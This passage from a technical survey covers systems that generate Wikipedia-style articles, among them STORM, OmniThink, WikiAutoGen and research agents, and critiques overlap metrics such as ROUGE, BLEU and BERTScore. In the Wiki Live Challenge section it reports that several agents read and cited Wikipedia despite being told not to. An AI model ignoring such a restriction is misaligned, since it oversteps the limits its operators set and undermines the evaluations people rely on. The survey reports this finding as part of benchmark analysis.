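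To find out what the sentences were about, they used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together. It produced 40 topics for companies, 20 for films and 30 for animals. One company topic includes "base", "office" and "headquarters", and the program assigned it to a sentence about where the software firm Epos Now has its head offices.

The network has two decoders. The first produces a list of numbers for each planned sentence and learns to predict the sentence's topic from it. The second turns each list into a sentence. For an animal, the plan might cover classification, range and wingspan. The plan can differ from one subject to the next, unlike Sauper and Barzilay's template.

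The researchers compared this system with a Transformer encoder-decoder and a network without a plan. People answered 40 questions for each category using the generated leads, and judges ranked the three systems, with 1 as the best.

| Category | ROUGE-L: Transformer | ROUGE-L: planned | Question score: Transformer | Question score: planned | Average rank: Transformer | Average rank: planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
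| Companies | 20.4 | 21.4 | 5 | 7 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Films | 31.0 | 32.3 | 6 | 7 | 2.27 | 1.98 |
| Animals | 40.0 | 37.9 | 9 | 9.33 | 1.87 | 2.09 |

The planned leads contained the answers to more questions in every category, even for animals, where their ROUGE-L was lower. The researchers also wrote that judges ranked their system best overall, but its average rank across the categories was 1.98, against 2.00 for the Transformer, and it did worse on animals. A version that planned sentences without predicting their topics scored only 0.1 to 0.8 ROUGE-L points lower, so most of the gain over the unplanned network for companies and films came from writing sentence by sentence.

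A plan can specify which kinds of fact to include, but it doesn't ensure that the facts are correct. The entomologist Grote described one moth in 1881, and its wingspan is about 35 millimetres. The planned lead correctly named Grote but gave the year as 1878 and the wingspan as 20 millimetres. Another planned lead described a Swiss film about Mary, Queen of Scots, as a German film about "Mary Ellen of Scots".

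### Full biographies with citations

Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, went beyond the lead and added citations. Their program writes a biography one section at a time:

1. It searches the web for the person's name, occupation and the section heading.
2. It converts this query and each sentence in the results into lists of numbers, and keeps the roughly 40 sentences that match the query best.
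3. BART, an encoder-decoder that had already learned from general text, writes the section from these sentences. It can also draw on stored calculations from the previous section, which should reduce repetition.
4. The program cites the documents that the sentences came from at the end of the section.
5. BART writes the next heading, and the process starts again.

The researchers trained the system on 677,085 biographies from WikiSum. Adding the section heading to a query of name and occupation raised ROUGE-L from 19.8 to 21.4. In a separate test, writing one section at a time instead of all at once raised it from 14.4 to 15.9. These scores are for whole biographies, so they are not comparable with the scores for leads.

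Unlike the earlier raters, Fan and Gardent's annotators checked the content, comparing 100 generated sections, sentence by sentence, with the human-written sections and the cited documents. Of the generated information, 68% was not in the human-written section, and the cited web evidence supported only 17% of this added material. More than half of the generated information therefore had no support in either. The standard was strict, since a sentence with one unsupported detail counted as unsupported. The generated sections also lacked 71% of the information in the human-written ones. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that uses language models to make similar comparisons.

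Much of the missing information was not available to the program. Fan and Gardent checked 250 sentences from human-written biographies and found that the web evidence lacked about half of the information. The rest was at least partly there, but the program had not selected it.

When the program lacked evidence, it still wrote full sections with citations. One sample gives the ornithologist Joan Paton's year of death as 1962, but a later section, with two citations, states that she joined the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1964, retired in 1972 and died in 1984. Another sample begins with the Canadian film director Ashley McKenzie, then describes her as a contestant on *The X Factor* and the daughter of a member of the Beatles, probably because the program mixed up people with similar names. The citations show only which documents the selected sentences came from. The program did not check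 whether those documents supported the text.

Volunteers who write about women for Wikipedia often have trouble finding enough online evidence. To study this problem, Fan and Gardent collected 1,527 biographies of women. The web pages they found contained 24.9% of the words in the human-written biographies, compared with 39.8% for a random sample from WikiSum.

| Test biographies | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
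| WikiSum | 21.8 |
| Women in science | 19.7 |
| Women, general group | 19.3 |
| Women in Asia | 18.4 |
| Women in Africa | 17.3 |

The gap between WikiSum and the women's biographies may not be due to gender alone. WikiSum's evidence includes the pages that editors cited and separate search results for each heading. For each woman, Fan and Gardent searched a web archive for her name and occupation and kept at most 20 results. They did not collect men's biographies this way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of gender from that of the search method. The differences among the groups of women are better evidence that some people are harder to write about, because Fan and Gardent used the same search method for all of them.

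Fan and Gardent then trained the model further on biographies of other women, so that it would handle poor evidence better. This raised the scores for women in Asia and Africa by only about half a point. More training could not supply facts missing from the web pages.

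## Language models that search, outline and write

A large language model given only a title can write an orderly article in the right style within a minute. Whether the article contains enough facts, and whether they are true, depends mostly on what the program does before the model starts writing.

### Why a title is not enough

A model can draw on thousands of pages from its training for a famous subject, but it may have seen one page or none about a small lighthouse. It then invents plausible details, such as a builder and a date, or writes in generalities, like the network that Liu and colleagues gave only a title. Bayer recounts experiments in which Wikipedia editors got articles that looked good at first but were full of false statements and cited publications that don't exist. The prompts in *LLMpedia* (2026), which describes an encyclopedia written from a model's own knowledge, set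 a target of 30 to 50 links to other articles for a well-known subject but only 8 to 15 for an obscure one.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program searches the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt, and the model writes from them and cites them. The model can then use facts that were missing from its training, and readers can check its sources. But a single search for the title tends to return pages that repeat the same basics. Shao and colleagues found that asking a model for better search questions did not help much either, since it mostly produced simple ones beginning with "what", "when" or "where", so they designed STORM to generate better ones.

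### How STORM writes an article

Suppose the topic is the invented lighthouse at Corran Point.

1. **Related articles.** The model names similar subjects, such as other lighthouses, and the program fetches the section headings of their Wikipedia articles.
2. **Perspectives.** From these headings, the model makes up five editors with different interests, perhaps a naval historian and an engineer. The program adds a sixth who covers the basic facts.
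3. **Interviews.** The model plays each editor in turn, and also an expert whom the editor interviews. If the editor asks why the light closed, the model turns the question into search queries, the program filters the results, and the model writes the expert's answer from the remaining pages. If the answer mentions an automatic beacon, the editor can then ask who installed it. Each interview has up to five questions, so there can be 30 in all.
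4. **Outline.** The model drafts an outline from the title alone, then revises it using the interviews.
5. **Sections.** The collected pages are usually too long for one prompt. For each section, the program selects those closest in meaning to the section's headings, and the model writes from them with citations.
6. **Finishing.** Because the model writes the sections separately, they may overlap. It receives the whole article, deletes repeated information and adds a lead.

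The filter in step 3 removes only the sites that Wikipedia's editors have listed as unreliable. In their experiments, Shao and colleagues also removed the Wikipedia article on the topic, but not other Wikipedia pages. STORM's article on the 2022 Crimean Bridge explosion cites Wikipedia's article on the bridge, which Wikipedia's editors are not allowed to do.

One of the developers estimated in 2024 that generating an article with GPT-4 cost about 84 cents, including searches. Bayer paid about the same with another version of the program.

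Shao and colleagues print a complete STORM article about the late Foo Fighters drummer Taylor Hawkins. It has eight sections and cites about 30 sources, and most of it reads well. But it gives his birthplace as Fort Walton, Texas, instead of Fort Worth. It also says repeatedly that his career began in Alanis Morissette's band, then says he had drummed for Sass Jordan before that. STORM's last step checks the article for repetition, but no step checks it for contradictions.

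### FreshWiki

Language models have learned from Wikipedia, so a test on old articles would partly measure memory. Shao and colleagues built their test set, FreshWiki, from the 100 most-edited English articles of each month from February 2022 to September 2023. They kept those that an automatic quality rating placed in about the top 3% of Wikipedia, and left out lists and articles without subsections. They selected by edits and quality because most new articles begin as stubs. The experiments used 100 articles of under 3,000 words, which averaged 2,159 words and 90 references.

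FreshWiki's selection of heavily edited articles has two weaknesses. Some of these articles, such as the one on Lahaina, Hawaii, are old, so the model may have been trained on earlier versions. Heavily edited subjects also tend to be in the news and have many web pages about them, so results on FreshWiki are weak evidence of how well a system writes about obscure subjects, where retrieval should matter most.

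The researchers compared STORM with three simpler programs. "Direct" used no search. "RAG" searched once for the title and wrote the article in one go. "Outline RAG" made an outline from the same search, then searched again for each heading and wrote section by section. Entity recall is the share of named people, places and other entities in the human-written article that also appear in the generated one. A model judge rated coverage from 1 to 5.

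| System | ROUGE-1 | Entity recall | Coverage rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25.6 | 5.1 | 4.16 |
| RAG | 28.5 | 7.6 | 4.08 |
| Outline RAG | 44.3 | 12.6 | 4.70 |
| STORM | 45.8 | 14.1 | 4.88 |
| STORM without an outline | 26.8 | 7.4 | 4.37 |

Writing section by section from an outline made by far the largest difference. Without it, STORM scored below plain RAG on ROUGE-1, even though the model still had all the interviews. Some of the gain is probably due to length, because a model that writes a whole article at once tends to write less, and a shorter text shares fewer words with the human one. The interviews and perspectives, which distinguish STORM from outline RAG, added only 1.6 points of ROUGE-1, which could be due to chance. Their gain in entity recall was statistically significant, but even STORM left out about 86% of the names in the human articles.

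Wikipedia editors also preferred STORM's articles to those from outline RAG, though they found them less informative than real Wikipedia pages.

### Which parts of the research helped

To study the earlier steps, Shao and colleagues scored the outlines separately. Their main measure, heading soft recall, gives partial credit for headings with similar meanings. In a list of headings *A*, each heading counts as

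count(*A*ᵢ) = 1 ÷ Σⱼ sim(*A*ᵢ, *A*ⱼ)

where sim is the similarity between two headings and the sum includes the heading itself. The size of the list, |*A*|, is the total of these counts, so two identical headings count as one. For human headings *G* and generated headings *P*,

recall = (|*G*| + |*P*| − |*G* ∪ *P*|) ÷ |*G*|

Suppose the human headings are "Construction" and "Closure", the generated ones are "Construction" and "Visitors", and different headings have a similarity of zero. Each list has size 2 and the combined list has size 3, so recall is (2 + 2 − 3) ÷ 2, or 50%.

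| Outline written by GPT-4 | Heading soft recall | Entity recall in headings | Pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 87.7 | 34.8 | – |
| RAG | 89.6 | 42.4 | – |
| RAG with a second round of searches | 91.4 | 43.5 | – |
| STORM | 92.7 | 45.9 | 100 |
| STORM without perspectives | 92.4 | 42.7 | 54 |
| STORM without conversations | 88.8 | 39.3 | 40 |

All versions of STORM asked the same number of questions. In the version without conversations, the model had to write all its questions before reading any answers, and its outlines were worse than those from a single search for the title. The method therefore depended on follow-up questions. Perspectives nearly doubled the number of pages found but raised heading soft recall by only 0.3 points.

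STORM's advantage was also smaller with a stronger model. When GPT-3.5 wrote the outlines, STORM scored 6 points higher on soft recall than the next-best method, but with GPT-4 the difference was 1.4 points.

### Building the outline from the evidence

STORM revises its outline from the interviews without checking whether the collected pages can fill each section. The program that Yu and colleagues built collects facts first and derives the headings from them. It searches for the topic, extracts short statements from the pages, summarises them, and uses the summary to choose subtopics for further searches. It then groups similar statements, and a language model proposes headings from summaries of the groups. Each statement *m* goes under the heading *l* that is closest to it in meaning:

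*l** = argmax_*l* sim(*m*, *l*)

For Corran Point, the height of the tower might go under "Design" and the date the light went dark under "Closure". If a section has too many statements, the program divides it into subsections in the same way. The model then writes each section from its statements and adds the citations afterwards.

Yu and colleagues tested the program on FreshWiki and on WikiStart, a new set of 100 short articles that editors had marked for expansion. Their RAG baseline searches for each heading, so it corresponds to Shao and colleagues' outline RAG. The ROUGE-1 scores here measure recall.

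| System | FreshWiki: ROUGE-1 | FreshWiki: entity recall | WikiStart: ROUGE-1 | WikiStart: entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 47.4 | 16.2 | 60.6 | 26.2 |
| STORM | 43.5 | 13.4 | 59.4 | 20.1 |
| Yu and colleagues' program | 50.4 | 19.0 | 67.3 | 31.3 |

On average, the new program's articles cited 49 of the 65 web pages it had kept for each FreshWiki topic, while RAG's cited 23 of 77. The researchers also removed the subtopic searches and the hierarchy separately on a sample of 50 topics, and found that both had helped. Without the subtopic searches, the program found 18 pages instead of 54, and its articles had 84 names instead of 141. Without the hierarchy, it found as many pages as the full program, but its articles had only 105 names.

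The high WikiStart scores are less impressive than they look, because the program's articles average 2,049 words against 249 for the human ones, and recall doesn't penalise the extra text. GPT-4o, which wrote the generated articles, had also probably learned from the human ones in training, since nobody had edited them since 2022. FreshWiki was designed to avoid this overlap with training data.

*ConvergeWriter* (2025) describes a similar reversal. Its program groups the source documents before making the outline, writes each main section from the matching group, and adds the introduction and conclusion last.

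### More facts per word, and pictures

*OmniThink* (Xi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce repetition in generated articles. One STORM article about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, states several times that DeepMind developed it. OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics and searches for information on each branch. After every round, the model condenses the results into a list of main ideas, which guides the next searches and later the outline.

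The researchers defined knowledge density as the number of distinct facts in an article divided by its length. If a 100-word passage makes ten statements and three of them repeat earlier ones, it has seven facts per 100 words. With GPT-4o as the writer, OmniThink scored 22.3 on the researchers' scale, well above STORM's 19.3 but barely above the 22.1 of plain RAG, which uses no special method. The measure counts false statements as well as true ones.

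*WikiAutoGen* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added pictures and a review step. Several copies of a model research the topic and discuss it. A reasoning model comments on the text from the viewpoints of a supervisor, writer, reader and editor, and the program revises it. The program then decides where pictures would help, searches for them and adjusts the text to fit. The 300 test topics came from Wikipedia articles of under 500 characters, so they are closer to the obscure subjects that FreshWiki lacks.

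For topics given as text, GPT-4o rated WikiAutoGen's articles at 78.7 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for STORM and 64.0 for OmniThink. Tests with parts of the program removed showed that, for topics given only as a picture, the outline accounted for most of the gain. It raised the average from 48.8 to 72.9, and adding the discussion and review raised it to 77.5. But the review step includes requests for better engagement and consistency, two of the nine qualities GPT-4o rated, so it can raise the score without making the articles more accurate.

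In all these papers the researchers' own system comes first, but the order of the others changes. Xi and colleagues ranked OmniThink above STORM, while Yang and colleagues ranked it below. Shao and colleagues found STORM slightly better than outline RAG. Yu and colleagues found it clearly worse, but they ran STORM on a different search service from the other programs, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Settings can also affect the results, and they differ between papers. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which uses STORM as a baseline for another task, gives the program's default as three perspectives with three rounds of questions each, whereas Shao and colleagues used five perspectives with five rounds each. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about which design is best.

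### Research agents without a fixed procedure

STORM's developers fixed the order of its steps in advance, whereas the model in a research agent chooses each step as it goes. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines such an agent with three tools, for searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. The model searches and fetches pages until it has enough material, then writes a report from the pages it has collected.

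*Wiki Live Challenge* reports a test of 11 such systems in December 2025. They wrote articles on 100 subjects whose Wikipedia articles were less than ten months old and had passed editors' review. For each subject, a model judge compared the generated article with Wikipedia's on 39 points of style, neutrality and breadth, and had to pick a winner on each. Google's agent with Gemini 3 Pro won 58% of these comparisons. An open-source agent won 54% with GPT-5 and 21% with GPT-4.1, with the rest of the program unchanged.

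The agents did much worse on content. The best agent included 31% of the facts in Wikipedia's articles, and the Gemini 3 Pro agent included 29%. On a page about parasitic ants, all the agents covered the general definitions but missed precise figures such as gene counts. Depending on the system, 8% to 25% of statements contradicted Wikipedia.

Several agents also read Wikipedia despite being told not to. The Gemini 3 Pro agent cited the Wikipedia article it was being compared with for 23% of its statements, and Perplexity's agent did so for 34%. The researchers excluded these statements when they measured coverage, but not when they judged the writing, so some of the writing scores may be too high.

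The closest thing to a direct comparison with STORM is in *GEIS* (Zhang, Hu and Ou, July 2026). The researchers gave a general-purpose agent running GPT-5.4 written instructions for planning, drafting, checking and revising an article, along with tools for finding pictures and drawing diagrams. On 20 topics, a judge model rated its articles above STORM's for both structure and content. The agent scored 8 points out of 100 higher with the instructions than without them, although 30 of the 100 points were for visuals and the quality of the PDF file. The researchers then turned the judge's recurring criticisms into eight new rules, such as a minimum number of sources, and the average score rose from 82.9 to 87.0. This second gain is weaker evidence of better articles, because the rules were based on criticisms from the same judge that awarded the scores.

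In October 2026, a larger test, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), measured how much 16 agents covered in research reports, which resemble encyclopedia articles. The researchers started from 48 Wikipedia articles, followed links up to three steps away, and turned the connections between subjects into a hidden checklist of about 300 items for each of 144 research questions. Breadth measures how many main directions a report covers, and depth measures how far it follows each chain of connections. The overall score is √(breadth × depth), so depth alone can't make up for a very narrow scope.

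Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 57%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51%. Both are general models with ordinary web search, and both beat the three dedicated research products tested, the best of which scored 49%. A good report could reasonably leave out many of the 300 items, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that 43% of the necessary content was missing.

Qwen3.8 Max scored 37% with its own web search and 48% with a fixed workflow that the researchers had designed. The workflow searched a copy of Wikipedia, which the researchers had also used to make the checklist, so the model had easier access to the answers. The higher score therefore may not mean that a fixed procedure works better.

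General agents can thus handle everything from finding sources to writing a finished article with citations, without STORM's perspectives and interviews. Written instructions still improved the result in July 2026, and the tests show larger gaps in coverage than in prose. The strongest models available in December 2026 are newer than those tested, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

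### Wrong subjects, borrowed bias and invented links

Retrieval makes a language model less likely to invent facts from memory, but the search engine may return pages about something with a similar name. When Bayer had STORM write about the German Press Council, its references included pages on Luxembourg's press council, the German Ethics Council, and Germany's role in the UN Security Council. Yang and colleagues show a worse case, in which an earlier system was asked about the antiseptic benzoxonium chloride and wrote about benzalkonium chloride instead. Such errors are especially likely with obscure subjects, because there are few correct pages to find. A citation check can miss them, since the cited page may support the sentence but be about a different subject.

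Articles also adopt the tone of their sources. Many web pages about a dead musician are tributes, and STORM's article on Hawkins calls him "an unforgettable icon" who left "an indelible mark on rock music". The source filter doesn't prevent this, because a respected newspaper can publish a tribute. Promotional pages have the same effect on articles about other subjects.

The third problem is invented links between facts, which break Wikipedia's rule against original research. LK-99 is a material that some researchers announced in 2023 as a room-temperature superconductor. STORM's article on LK-99 says that people have compared the material's performance with the video game *Battlefield 2042*, and cites a guide to the game's graphics settings. The invented link in its article on Lahaina is more plausible, and so harder to correct. The article says that religion has remained the most important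 part of life there throughout the town's history, but the cited page discusses religion in Hawaii and never mentions Lahaina.

Finding more sources does not stop the model from drawing false connections between unrelated facts, and it gives the model more such facts to connect. Checking the facts one at a time may not reveal the problem, because each fact can be true even if the connection between them is false.

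## Scoring by overlap with the human-written article

Researchers have mostly judged generated articles by counting the words they share with Wikipedia's article on the same subject, which serves as the reference. The count is fast and needs no human judges. But it measures wording, so a false sentence that uses the reference's words can easily score higher than a true one that uses different words.

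### What the scores count

In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, described a family of scores for comparing a program's summary with a human-written one. The simplest, ROUGE-1, compares single words. If a word *w* occurs *c*_G(*w*) times in the generated text and *c*_R(*w*) times in the reference article, the number of matches is

*M* = Σ_w min(*c*_G(*w*), *c*_R(*w*))

With *n* words in the generated text and *m* in the reference article,

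- precision = *M* ÷ *n*
- recall = *M* ÷ *m*
- F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision favours short texts, because each word that isn't in the reference article lowers it, while recall favours long ones, because an extra word can raise it but never lower it. F penalises texts much shorter or longer than the reference article. Lin's contests used recall alone, which was reasonable because every system had to write to a fixed length. Liu and colleagues chose F because their networks could write leads of any length.

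ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L replaces *M* with the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. For texts of several sentences, it combines each reference sentence's matches across all the generated sentences.

BLEU is slightly older. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it for machine translation in 2002. It starts from *p*ₙ, the share of the generated text's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference text, for *n* from 1 to 4. A repeated word earns credit only as often as the reference text contains it. Otherwise "the the the the the the the" would get full marks against "The cat is on the mat", instead of 2/7. The score is

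BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the generated length *c* is at least the reference length *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter. BLEU is therefore a kind of precision, with a penalty to stop programs from writing too little.

Entity recall ignores everything except names. With *E*_G and *E*_R as the sets of people, places and other named things in the two texts,

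entity recall = |*E*_G ∩ *E*_R| ÷ |*E*_R|

Shao and colleagues used a language tool called FLAIR to find the names in STORM's articles.

Suppose the reference article contains the sentence "She was born in Leeds in 1931." The table shows how three other sentences score against it. Both ROUGE scores are F-scores, and the year counts as a named entity.

| Generated sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Entity recall |
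|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in York in 1931" (false) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| "She died in Leeds in 1931" (false) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| "Her birthplace was Leeds, the year 1931" (true) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 |

The York sentence shares six of its seven words with the reference sentence, while the true sentence shares three. BLEU scores the true sentence zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Entity recall ranks the true sentence above the York one, but it gives full marks to the sentence that reports her birth as her death.

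ROUGE-1 also ignores word order. "The gunman killed police" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score against "Police killed the gunman", but a ROUGE-L score of 0.5. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) scrambled the words of financial summaries, and their ROUGE-1 scores did not change.

### The case for counting words

Human judges are slow. Lin estimated that it takes more than 3,000 hours to judge a large summarisation contest by hand, even with only a few simple questions about each summary. Papineni and colleagues wanted a measure that developers could run after each day's changes. An overlap score also gives the same result each time, so two laboratories with the same texts can check each other's figures.

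Lin also found that ROUGE scores correlated with human marks for systems in the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of American summarisation contests, from 2001 to 2003. For 100-word summaries of single documents, the correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.98 in the 2002 data and 0.76 in the smaller 2001 set. The correlations were only 0.48 to 0.66 for summaries of several documents at once, a task more like writing an encyclopedia article. They rose to between 0.71 and 0.86 when Lin ignored very common words such as "the".

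ROUGE can still agree with human judges on longer summaries. For multi-document summaries of 200 and 400 words, ROUGE-1 had correlations of 0.74 to 0.84 with the judges' scores, although these figures used more than one human-written summary where available. Some of this agreement was built in, because the judges had marked how much of a single human-written summary each system covered, so they and ROUGE were both measuring closeness to a human text.

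Researchers who generated Wikipedia articles made similar arguments. In Sauper's thesis, ROUGE-1 ranked the full system and two simpler programs in the same order as human readers did. She concluded that developers could rely on the automatic score, although it did not rank the oracle as readers did.

Liu and colleagues suspected that ROUGE suits Wikipedia better than most kinds of text because its articles are fairly uniform in style. If nearly every biography opens with a name, dates and an occupation in the same order, a good new biography should share that phrasing. Their human raters did prefer the models with higher ROUGE scores, but the raters could see Wikipedia's text as they chose, which may have led them to favour output that resembled it.

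The uniform style can also be a weakness, because a program can raise its overlap score by matching the style without getting more of the facts. In *WETBench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write lead sections from the rest of the article. They compared several prompts using overlap scores and a separate measure of factual agreement, which checks whether the two texts give the same answers to questions. Adding instructions and one example of a good lead raised ROUGE-1 in English from 0.37 to 0.47 and BLEU from 0.06 to 0.18. Factual agreement rose only from 0.45 to 0.46, so nearly all of the gain in overlap came from sounding more like Wikipedia.

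### Fluent text that scores badly

Until about 2022, researchers distrusted small differences in ROUGE but generally took a gap of five points or more as a sign of real improvement. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, given only a written instruction, with two models trained on standard summarisation datasets. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 from the BBC, three people chose the best and worst summaries. They strongly preferred GPT-3's, although these scored about seven ROUGE-L points lower on average than those of the earlier leading models.

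The trained models had learned the style of the human-written summaries in their datasets. On CNN articles, for example, they copied a lot and included many names and figures, while GPT-3 gave a broader overview in its own words. GPT-3's sentences were also longer, at 23 words against 15 or 16, which may be why some readers preferred it. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to use ROUGE to compare a network trained on Wikipedia with a language model that is only given instructions, because training gives the network an advantage in phrasing that is unrelated to content.

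People can also notice differences that ROUGE scores barely reflect. STORM beat outline RAG by only 1.6 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.2 on ROUGE-L. When pairs of Wikipedia editors compared the two systems' articles on 20 topics, they chose STORM's in 26 of 40 judgements. The systems' ratings differed most clearly on organisation, which ROUGE-1 doesn't measure because it counts matching words regardless of their order. However, 40 judgements is a small sample, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twelve.

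Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, examined what kinds of word matches make up ROUGE-1 scores. They used summaries from contests in 2008 and 2009 in which experts had marked every phrase that expressed a separate piece of information. For each matched word, they checked whether it belonged to the same piece of information in both texts. In the 2008 data, only 25% of the score came from such matches. Much of the rest came from words like "the" and from nouns that any text on the topic would contain.

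A score with this weakness can still rank systems correctly if texts that use more of the topic's vocabulary also tend to contain more of the right facts. That was probably true of many older systems, which copied sentences from their sources. It is less likely to be true of language models, which can use a topic's vocabulary fluently without having found any facts about the subject.

### BERTScore

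Researchers developed BERTScore partly to give credit for paraphrase. It uses BERT, a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. Let *B*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between word *i* of the reference article and word *j* of the generated text. Each reference word is paired with the generated word most similar to it, and

recall = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ

Precision compares the generated words to the reference words instead, and F combines the two as before. "Birthplace" can now count as a partial match for "born". But Leeds and York are both cities in Yorkshire and occur in similar sentences, so the error would probably lower the false sentence's score only slightly.

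Deutsch and Roth found that only 15% of BERTScore came from matching information, an even smaller share than for ROUGE. They also examined ten other automatic scores, and all ten agreed more closely with ROUGE than with the experts' count of shared information.

Quaremba and colleagues' data show the problem on Wikipedia text. They had GPT-4o mini write the opening paragraph of a section from three different prompts. The first gave only the article and section titles. The second added up to ten questions drawn from the human-written paragraph, such as "What is London's population?" The third also added passages from a web search.

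| Language and prompt | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Factual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, titles only | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| English, with questions | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| English, with questions and search | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Vietnamese, titles only | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Vietnamese, with questions and search | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

The paragraphs with a BERTScore of 0.76 had almost no facts in common with Wikipedia's. In English, adding a web search increased factual agreement, but BERTScore didn't reflect the gain. The Vietnamese paragraphs written from titles alone had a higher ROUGE-1 than the best English ones, but only a sixth of the factual agreement. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so the program was probably counting common syllables as shared words. Within each language, ROUGE-1 ranked the three prompts in the same order as factual agreement. The scores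 were more useful for comparing versions of one system than as absolute scores.

Other tests revealed different faults. In the study of financial summaries, researchers also dropped or replaced words, and BERTScore rated the original above the damaged version only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) reports that ROUGE and BLEU fell steadily as summaries went further off topic, while BERTScore showed no consistent trend. Both kinds of score changed when the researchers only made the prose longer.

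The two approaches also often differ from each other. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), ROUGE and BERTScore ranked pairs of long answers the same way in 63% of cases. If a human judge prefers one answer in each of the remaining pairs, one of the two scores must rank that pair differently from the judge. At least one score would therefore differ from the judge on 18% or more of all pairs.

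### When overlap agrees with people

The evidence since 2025 is mixed, and how well overlap works seems to depend on how much freedom the writer has. *BenGER* (2026) covers answers to German legal problems, where a good answer must follow particular steps and use particular terms. On 45 answers, the correlation with human grades was 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE, but only 0.32 for a score that compares the meanings of whole sentences. The graders' marking scheme was based on the same model solution that the scores used, so here too some agreement was to be expected.

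By contrast, *LLM-ReSum* (2026), which compares 14 automatic scores on seven datasets, reports that ROUGE-L agreed moderately with human judges on news summaries but that word-overlap scores did very poorly on long documents. Scores based on meaning also did poorly on government reports that averaged 27,631 words. Programs that write encyclopedia articles work from similarly long sources.

Radiologists' assessments of CT scan reports suggest that overlap scores detect omissions better than incorrect statements. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), reports with higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores tended to have fewer omissions, with correlations of −0.45 to −0.48. The correlations with incorrect statements were weaker, at −0.32 to −0.36. The same pattern is plausible for encyclopedia articles, because leaving out a whole subject removes dozens of matching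 words, while a wrong date removes only one. Low recall is therefore a reasonable warning that something is missing, but a high score is poor evidence that an article is accurate.

*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such comparisons, found that many reported either no correlation with human judgement or an inconsistent one. Researchers still use the scores, largely to compare their results with older ones. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025) acknowledges that ROUGE agrees only weakly with human judgement but still reports it. The organisers of a 2026 competition in answering scientific questions used ROUGE and BERTScore as their main measures, according to *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026).

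### One article as the answer key

Even a perfect measure of shared information would give some good articles low scores, because Wikipedia has only one article on each subject in each language to compare them with. Two good editors would choose different facts. One might describe a lighthouse's construction in detail and the other its keepers, and each article would score badly against the other.

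Human writers differ a great deal even when the content is fixed. A competent human translation of news stories got a BLEU score of 0.26 out of 1 when Papineni and colleagues compared it with two other human translations, and 0.35 when they compared it with four. Article writers have far more freedom than translators, so nobody knows what score an excellent new article should get.

Quaremba and colleagues' experiment suggests how much the choice of facts affects the score. Giving the model questions that the human paragraph answered nearly doubled its ROUGE-1 score in English, from 0.29 to 0.57, before it had searched for anything. Some of this gain may come from wording in the questions, but a program without them would lose many of those points just for covering different facts.

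Averaging scores over many articles reduces the effect of chance. When Papineni and colleagues scored five translators and programs against only one randomly chosen translation of each story, the ranking stayed the same. They advised taking those translations from several people, so that one person's style would not decide the result. Wikipedia articles meet that condition because they have many authors. But averaging cannot correct a consistent difference. If a system always includes historical background that Wikipedia's editors tend to leave out, it will lose points on every article, whether or not readers want the background.

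The reference article may also be wrong or out of date. If Wikipedia gave the woman's birthplace as York by mistake, a program that found the correct one would lose a point for it. If a test uses a 2023 copy of the article, a program that searches the web in 2026 will lose precision for every event it reports from after the copy was made. Sauper acknowledged that a generated article may contain valid information that Wikipedia's lacks, and gave this as a reason for having people read some of the articles.

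Short human-written articles are especially poor references for scoring. In Yu and colleagues' test on articles that needed expanding, the generated versions were about eight times as long as the human ones. With that difference in length, a generated article that contained every word of the human one would have a ROUGE-1 F-score of at most 0.22, but its recall would be 1 even if the rest were nonsense. Neither score measures whether the program improved the article, which was the goal.

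PARENT reduces this problem for infoboxes by also checking a text against its source record, but a full article has no complete record to check against. Test designers can choose better reference articles, as Shao and colleagues did for FreshWiki, but well-developed articles tend to cover subjects with plenty of sources.

### Copies of the answer among the sources

An overlap score means little if the program could access the reference article, a problem called reference leakage. The most obvious route is a web search, because the Wikipedia article is often among the top results for its own title and many other sites copy it.

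Liu and colleagues used a simple rule to find copies among their search results. For a page *d* and an article *a*, they calculated

*r*(*d*, *a*) = max over sections *s* of *a* of |words in both *d* and *s*| ÷ |words in *s*|

and discarded the page if *r* was above 0.5, which means that it contained more than half of the words in at least one section.

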